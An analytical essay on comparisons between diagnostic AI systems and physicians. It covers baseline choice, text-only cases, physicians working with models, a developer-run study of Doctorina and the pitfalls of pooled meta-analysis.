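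The right clinician baseline depends on what would happen to the patient without the AI. In a remote clinic with one generalist, it is the generalist. Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health division, told TechCrunch that the biggest problem in health care is the widening gap between the demand for medical expertise and its supply (quoted in Сизов). In a large teaching hospital, the patient would otherwise see a series of specialists, and outperforming a generalist working alone is little evidence that MAI-DxO would outperform those specialists.

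Buckley and colleagues found that the experts who discussed CPCs in print were right in 86% of cases from the 2000s and 2010s. That figure isn't directly comparable with MAI-DxO's 83%, because the experts received the full presentation instead of having to ask for each finding, and they could prepare their argument. Still, qualified doctors have scored from 20% to 86% on cases from the same series, depending on who they were and how they worked.

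A specialist baseline would also need a fair rule for choosing the specialist. If researchers sent every patient with Erdheim–Chester disease to an expert in histiocyte disorders, the choice of doctor would reveal much of the diagnosis. A more realistic design would start with a generalist, who would decide when to refer the patient and to whom. The score would then include patients the generalist sent to the wrong department.

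About 14 doctors diagnosed each of SDBench's 56 cases, so researchers could compute a crude team score from the existing data by treating the most common diagnosis for each case as the group's answer. If three doctors named the right disease and the other eleven each named a different wrong one, the group would be right even though only 21% of its members were. Combining the doctors' answers would be reasonable because MAI-DxO's highest score in 2025, 85.5%, also came from combining several simulated panels.

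### Do text-only cases favour the model?

In most of these comparisons, doctors work from text and cannot see or hear the patient. Critics object that this favours the model. Language models are also built to process text, while a doctor may be slower and less thorough when typing questions into a chat window.

The usual defense of comparing doctors and models on written notes is that both receive the same information. On this view, if the model names the disease more often, it made better use of the notes. The doctor's inability to see or hear the patient can't explain the difference, because the model couldn't see or hear the patient either.

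Comparing a model with a doctor on the same written notes is a fair test of diagnosis from text, but it doesn't show that the model would do better than a doctor who can examine the patient. Suppose that from the notes alone, a model diagnoses 75 of 100 patients correctly and a doctor 65, but the same doctor gets 80 right when examining the patients in person. Replacing the doctor at the bedside with the model would mean five fewer correct diagnoses. If a doctor wrote the notes, the model's 75 correct diagnoses also depend on that doctor having examined the patients first.

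Text-only results might not carry over to the bedside, but that doesn't mean doctors would outperform models there. Even with more information, clinicians don't always do better than a model. In the experiment by McDuff and colleagues, the clinicians saw images and laboratory tables that AMIE didn't, but AMIE still included the correct diagnosis more often.

In SDBench, doctors and models could ask for the same information, but a doctor who asked fewer questions learned less about the patient. Gathering information is a legitimate part of the test, though some of the doctors' disadvantage may come from the chat interface, which they would not have to use with a patient in front of them.

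Some medical work is normally done in writing. Wu and colleagues used questions that primary care doctors had sent electronically to specialists, who answer from the record without seeing the patient. The objection that text-only cases keep clinicians from seeing or hearing the patient is weak here, because specialists do neither in this work anyway.

### Doctors working with a model

Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose patients in vignettes using either conventional resources alone or conventional resources plus GPT-4. They scored the physicians' reasoning as well as their diagnoses.

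The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 18 points higher than the physicians without it. The adjusted difference between the physician groups was 2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8. A small benefit from giving physicians GPT-4 therefore remains possible, but a benefit of much more than 8 points is unlikely.

There are several possible reasons why GPT-4 scored higher alone than physicians did with its help. The researchers wrote the instructions for GPT-4 when it worked alone, whereas physicians had to decide what to ask it. Physicians may have used it to look up isolated facts instead of asking for a full diagnosis, or rejected its suggestions. GPT-4 may also have earned marks for thorough written explanations that busy doctors leave out. If so, its lead overstates how much physicians could have learned from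 it about the patient.

McDuff and colleagues found a larger benefit. Their clinicians listed possible diagnoses for a CPC without help, then revised the list using either search engines and other standard resources, or those resources plus AMIE. The lists included the correct diagnosis in 36.1% of cases without help, 44.4% with standard resources alone, and 51.7% with AMIE added.

AMIE appears to help clinicians by almost 16 points compared with no assistance, but by only about 7 compared with search. The second figure is a better estimate of what AMIE adds, because clinicians already have search engines. AMIE alone reached 59.1%, so the clinicians failed to use some of its correct suggestions.

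The two studies' results may differ partly because they scored answers differently. A clinician could improve a top-10 score by copying AMIE's suggestions into empty places on the list, because wrong suggestions carried no penalty. In the GPT-4 trial, physicians also had to justify their diagnoses.

Wu and colleagues ran a more recent randomized study with 101 generalist physicians in the United States. It tested management (which tests, drugs, referrals and follow-up a patient should have), so it is only indirect evidence about diagnosis. Each physician answered six specialist-level questions, two with conventional resources, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including commercial medical AI.

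Physicians scored significantly higher in both conditions that allowed AI. The gap was larger between physicians who used AI and those who didn't, but that comparison was not randomized, and physicians who chose to consult a model may have been more careful in other ways.

The physicians who did use GPT-5.4 sent it an average of only 1.8 messages per case, and sending more messages didn't predict a better score. They often left out good recommendations it had given them, and they scored lower than many AI systems alone. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than GPT-5.4, so their plans must have included useful actions that GPT-5.4 had missed.

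The scoring weighted completeness heavily, since a plan lost marks for each appropriate action it left out. An assistant can raise such a score considerably by reminding doctors to mention follow-up visits and warning signs. These reminders may be valuable to patients, but a higher score doesn't show that GPT-5.4 would help the same doctors recognize a disease they had overlooked.

### When the advice is wrong

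Chanda and colleagues studied which advice doctors accept. They asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them the answer and citations given by CORA, their system that looks up medical texts. CORA used Llama 4 Scout for this experiment. The physicians rated whether each citation supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answers.

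Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same, and one got worse. The published counts make it possible to reconstruct what happened in all 736 decisions:

| | CORA was right | CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 decisions, of which 467 stayed right | 48 decisions, of which 31 stayed right |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 decisions, of which physicians corrected 110 | 44 decisions, of which physicians corrected none |

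CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have scored higher by always copying its answer. They would have reached 94% if they had always known whether to trust CORA or themselves.

Each physician answered the same question twice, but the bottom-right cell suggests that a second look alone did not improve their answers. When CORA offered no correct answer, physicians never found one on their second attempt, although these questions may have been unusually hard.

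Physicians followed CORA's answers much more often when at least one citation seemed to support them, whether or not the answers were correct. When a physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician adopted CORA's answer 76.9% of the time with apparent support from a citation and 34.0% of the time without it. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician resisted CORA's answer in only 8 of 23 decisions (34.8%) with apparent support, compared with 23 of 25 (92.0%) without it.

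This doesn't prove that the citations caused the change, because the physicians decided which citations were supportive. Those who already found CORA's answer convincing might have been more likely to rate its sources as supportive. A randomized experiment could test this by attaching stronger or weaker citations to the same wrong answer. Some of the questions concerned treatment rather than diagnosis.

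CORA helped overall because it was right much more often than the physicians when the two disagreed. Among answers with apparent support, physicians accepted about 77% of useful corrections and 65% of harmful ones. At those rates, they would lose more correct answers than they gained if CORA offered more than about 1.2 harmful corrections for every useful one. That could happen in a group of patients for whom CORA is less accurate than the physicians, even if it is more accurate on average.

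The three studies with comparable percentages have one result in common:

| Study | What the score measures | Clinicians without the model | Clinicians with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | Diagnostic reasoning on vignettes | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| McDuff and colleagues, AMIE | Correct diagnosis on the list for a CPC | 44.4% (with search) | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues, CORA | Multiple-choice dermatology questions | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

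In all three studies, clinicians using the model scored below the model alone, so having a doctor make the final decision lowered accuracy on these tasks. But someone had already collected and written down the findings, so the studies don't measure what a doctor contributes by examining the patient or by noticing that the facts given to the model are wrong.

### A developer's own comparison

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) compared a commercial system called Doctorina with eight physicians and four general-purpose models. Six of the nine authors work with Doctorina or helped develop it. One of the six, Doctorina's co-founder and chief medical officer, helped design and supervise the study.

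The 150 invented patients spoke Polish, and their diagnoses followed the mix of common conditions in Poland's national health statistics. Clinicians from outside the company wrote the cases, and OpenAI's o3 played each patient, answering questions from a fixed set of facts. The physicians, five specialists and three second-year residents, each worked through 30 cases without reference materials in a single session of about six hours, or roughly 12 minutes per case.

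Doctorina's main diagnosis was correct in 82.0% of cases, compared with 57.0% for the eight physicians. The 95% interval for this 25-point difference is 17.7 to 32.7 points, which accounts for variation between cases but not between physicians. Doctorina's lead over individual physicians ranged from 6.7 to 46.7 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about 14 points. A rough interval that allowed for the choice of physicians would be about 13 to 37 points.

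Reviewers assessed the answers from Doctorina and the physicians together, but they could see the source of each one. Knowing the source probably matters less for deciding whether two names refer to the same disease than for rating a treatment plan, which leaves more room for opinion. The researchers also kept only one final rating per answer, so nobody can check how well the reviewers agreed.

The general-purpose models answered the cases more than two months later, and a second group of four physicians reviewed their answers, with one physician handling 104 of the 150 cases. Kimi K3 scored 78.7%, Claude Opus 5 74.0%, GPT-5.6-sol 70.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 66.7%. Doctorina was right on 17 cases that Kimi K3 missed and wrong on 12 that Kimi K3 got right, a lead of five cases. A slightly stricter reviewer in the second group could account for that lead, so the study doesn't show that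 Doctorina is more accurate than Kimi K3.

The company's staff also influenced which results were used. Doctorina went through all the cases four times. The researchers excluded two runs because the development lead said they came from a different version of the software. Of the remaining two, they chose the one with fewer technical failures for the main analysis. That choice hardly affected the comparison with physicians, since the other run gave a lead of 23.7 points. Publishing the scores of the excluded runs would show whether excluding them mattered.

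Nkansah and colleagues also disclose that they had planned to give top-1 and top-3 accuracy equal importance, but couldn't calculate top-3 from the reviewers' records. They replaced it with a measure of whether the main diagnosis matched any condition on the reference list. Doctorina scored 97.3% on this measure and the physicians scored 85.0%. The measure still assesses only one diagnosis per answer, not the whole differential.

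Doctorina may also have benefited because its doctor component ran on o3, the same model that played the patient. A model might interpret phrasing from another copy of itself unusually well. The effect was probably not large, because Kimi K3 came close to Doctorina's score without this advantage.

Even with these problems, the physicians were probably less accurate than Doctorina on these cases. All four general-purpose models also scored higher than the physicians, and their only special instruction was to pretend to be a doctor and consult a patient. But the result applies to eight doctors working in a chat window without references, and the evidence that Doctorina outperforms its competitors is much weaker than the evidence that it outperforms the physicians.

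The study also illustrates why diagnosis and care need separate scores. In 23 cases, Doctorina named the right disease but got less than a "good" rating for its tests or treatment. In 14 others, it named the wrong disease but got at least a "good" rating for both. A wrong diagnosis can lead to the right next step if the named disease and the actual one call for the same tests and initial treatment.

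### Why a pooled average doesn't settle the matter

Takita and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 83 studies in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison between generative AI and physicians*. The models' average accuracy was 52.1%. The review found no significant difference between models and physicians overall, or between models and non-expert physicians, but the models did worse than experts. Nkansah and colleagues note that 76% of the studies were at high risk of bias.

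The 52.1% figure combines results from models of different ages and abilities on different tasks, so it doesn't estimate how accurate any particular model is. The review also predates all the 2026 results. Even for a single model, the average depends on the mix of tasks. A model that scores 90% on multiple-choice questions and 40% on CPCs averages 65% if researchers run one study of each, but 50% if they run four CPC studies for every multiple-choice study.

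Clinician baselines vary just as much. Doctors scored about 20% on SDBench from memory, 36% with references, 47% on emergency cases and 57% in the Polish consultations. The average, 40%, doesn't match how doctors performed in any of the four settings.

Pooling can even reverse the result of a comparison. Suppose researchers test models in 10 studies with easy cases and 30 with hard ones, but include physicians in only 15 of them:

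| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Average over all studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 80% (10 studies) | 40% (30 studies) | 50% |
| Physicians | 75% (10 studies) | 35% (5 studies) | 62% |

The models are 5 points ahead on each kind of case, yet the physicians are 12 points ahead on average, because fewer of their results come from hard cases. Calculating the difference within each study before combining the differences avoids this error, but the result is still an average over different models, tasks and groups of physicians.

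The review's separate comparisons with experts and non-experts are more informative than its overall average because they show that the result depends on which doctors take part. For a decision about a particular system, a single study with relevant patients, and relevant doctors using their usual resources, would be more useful than an average of 83 studies on different questions.
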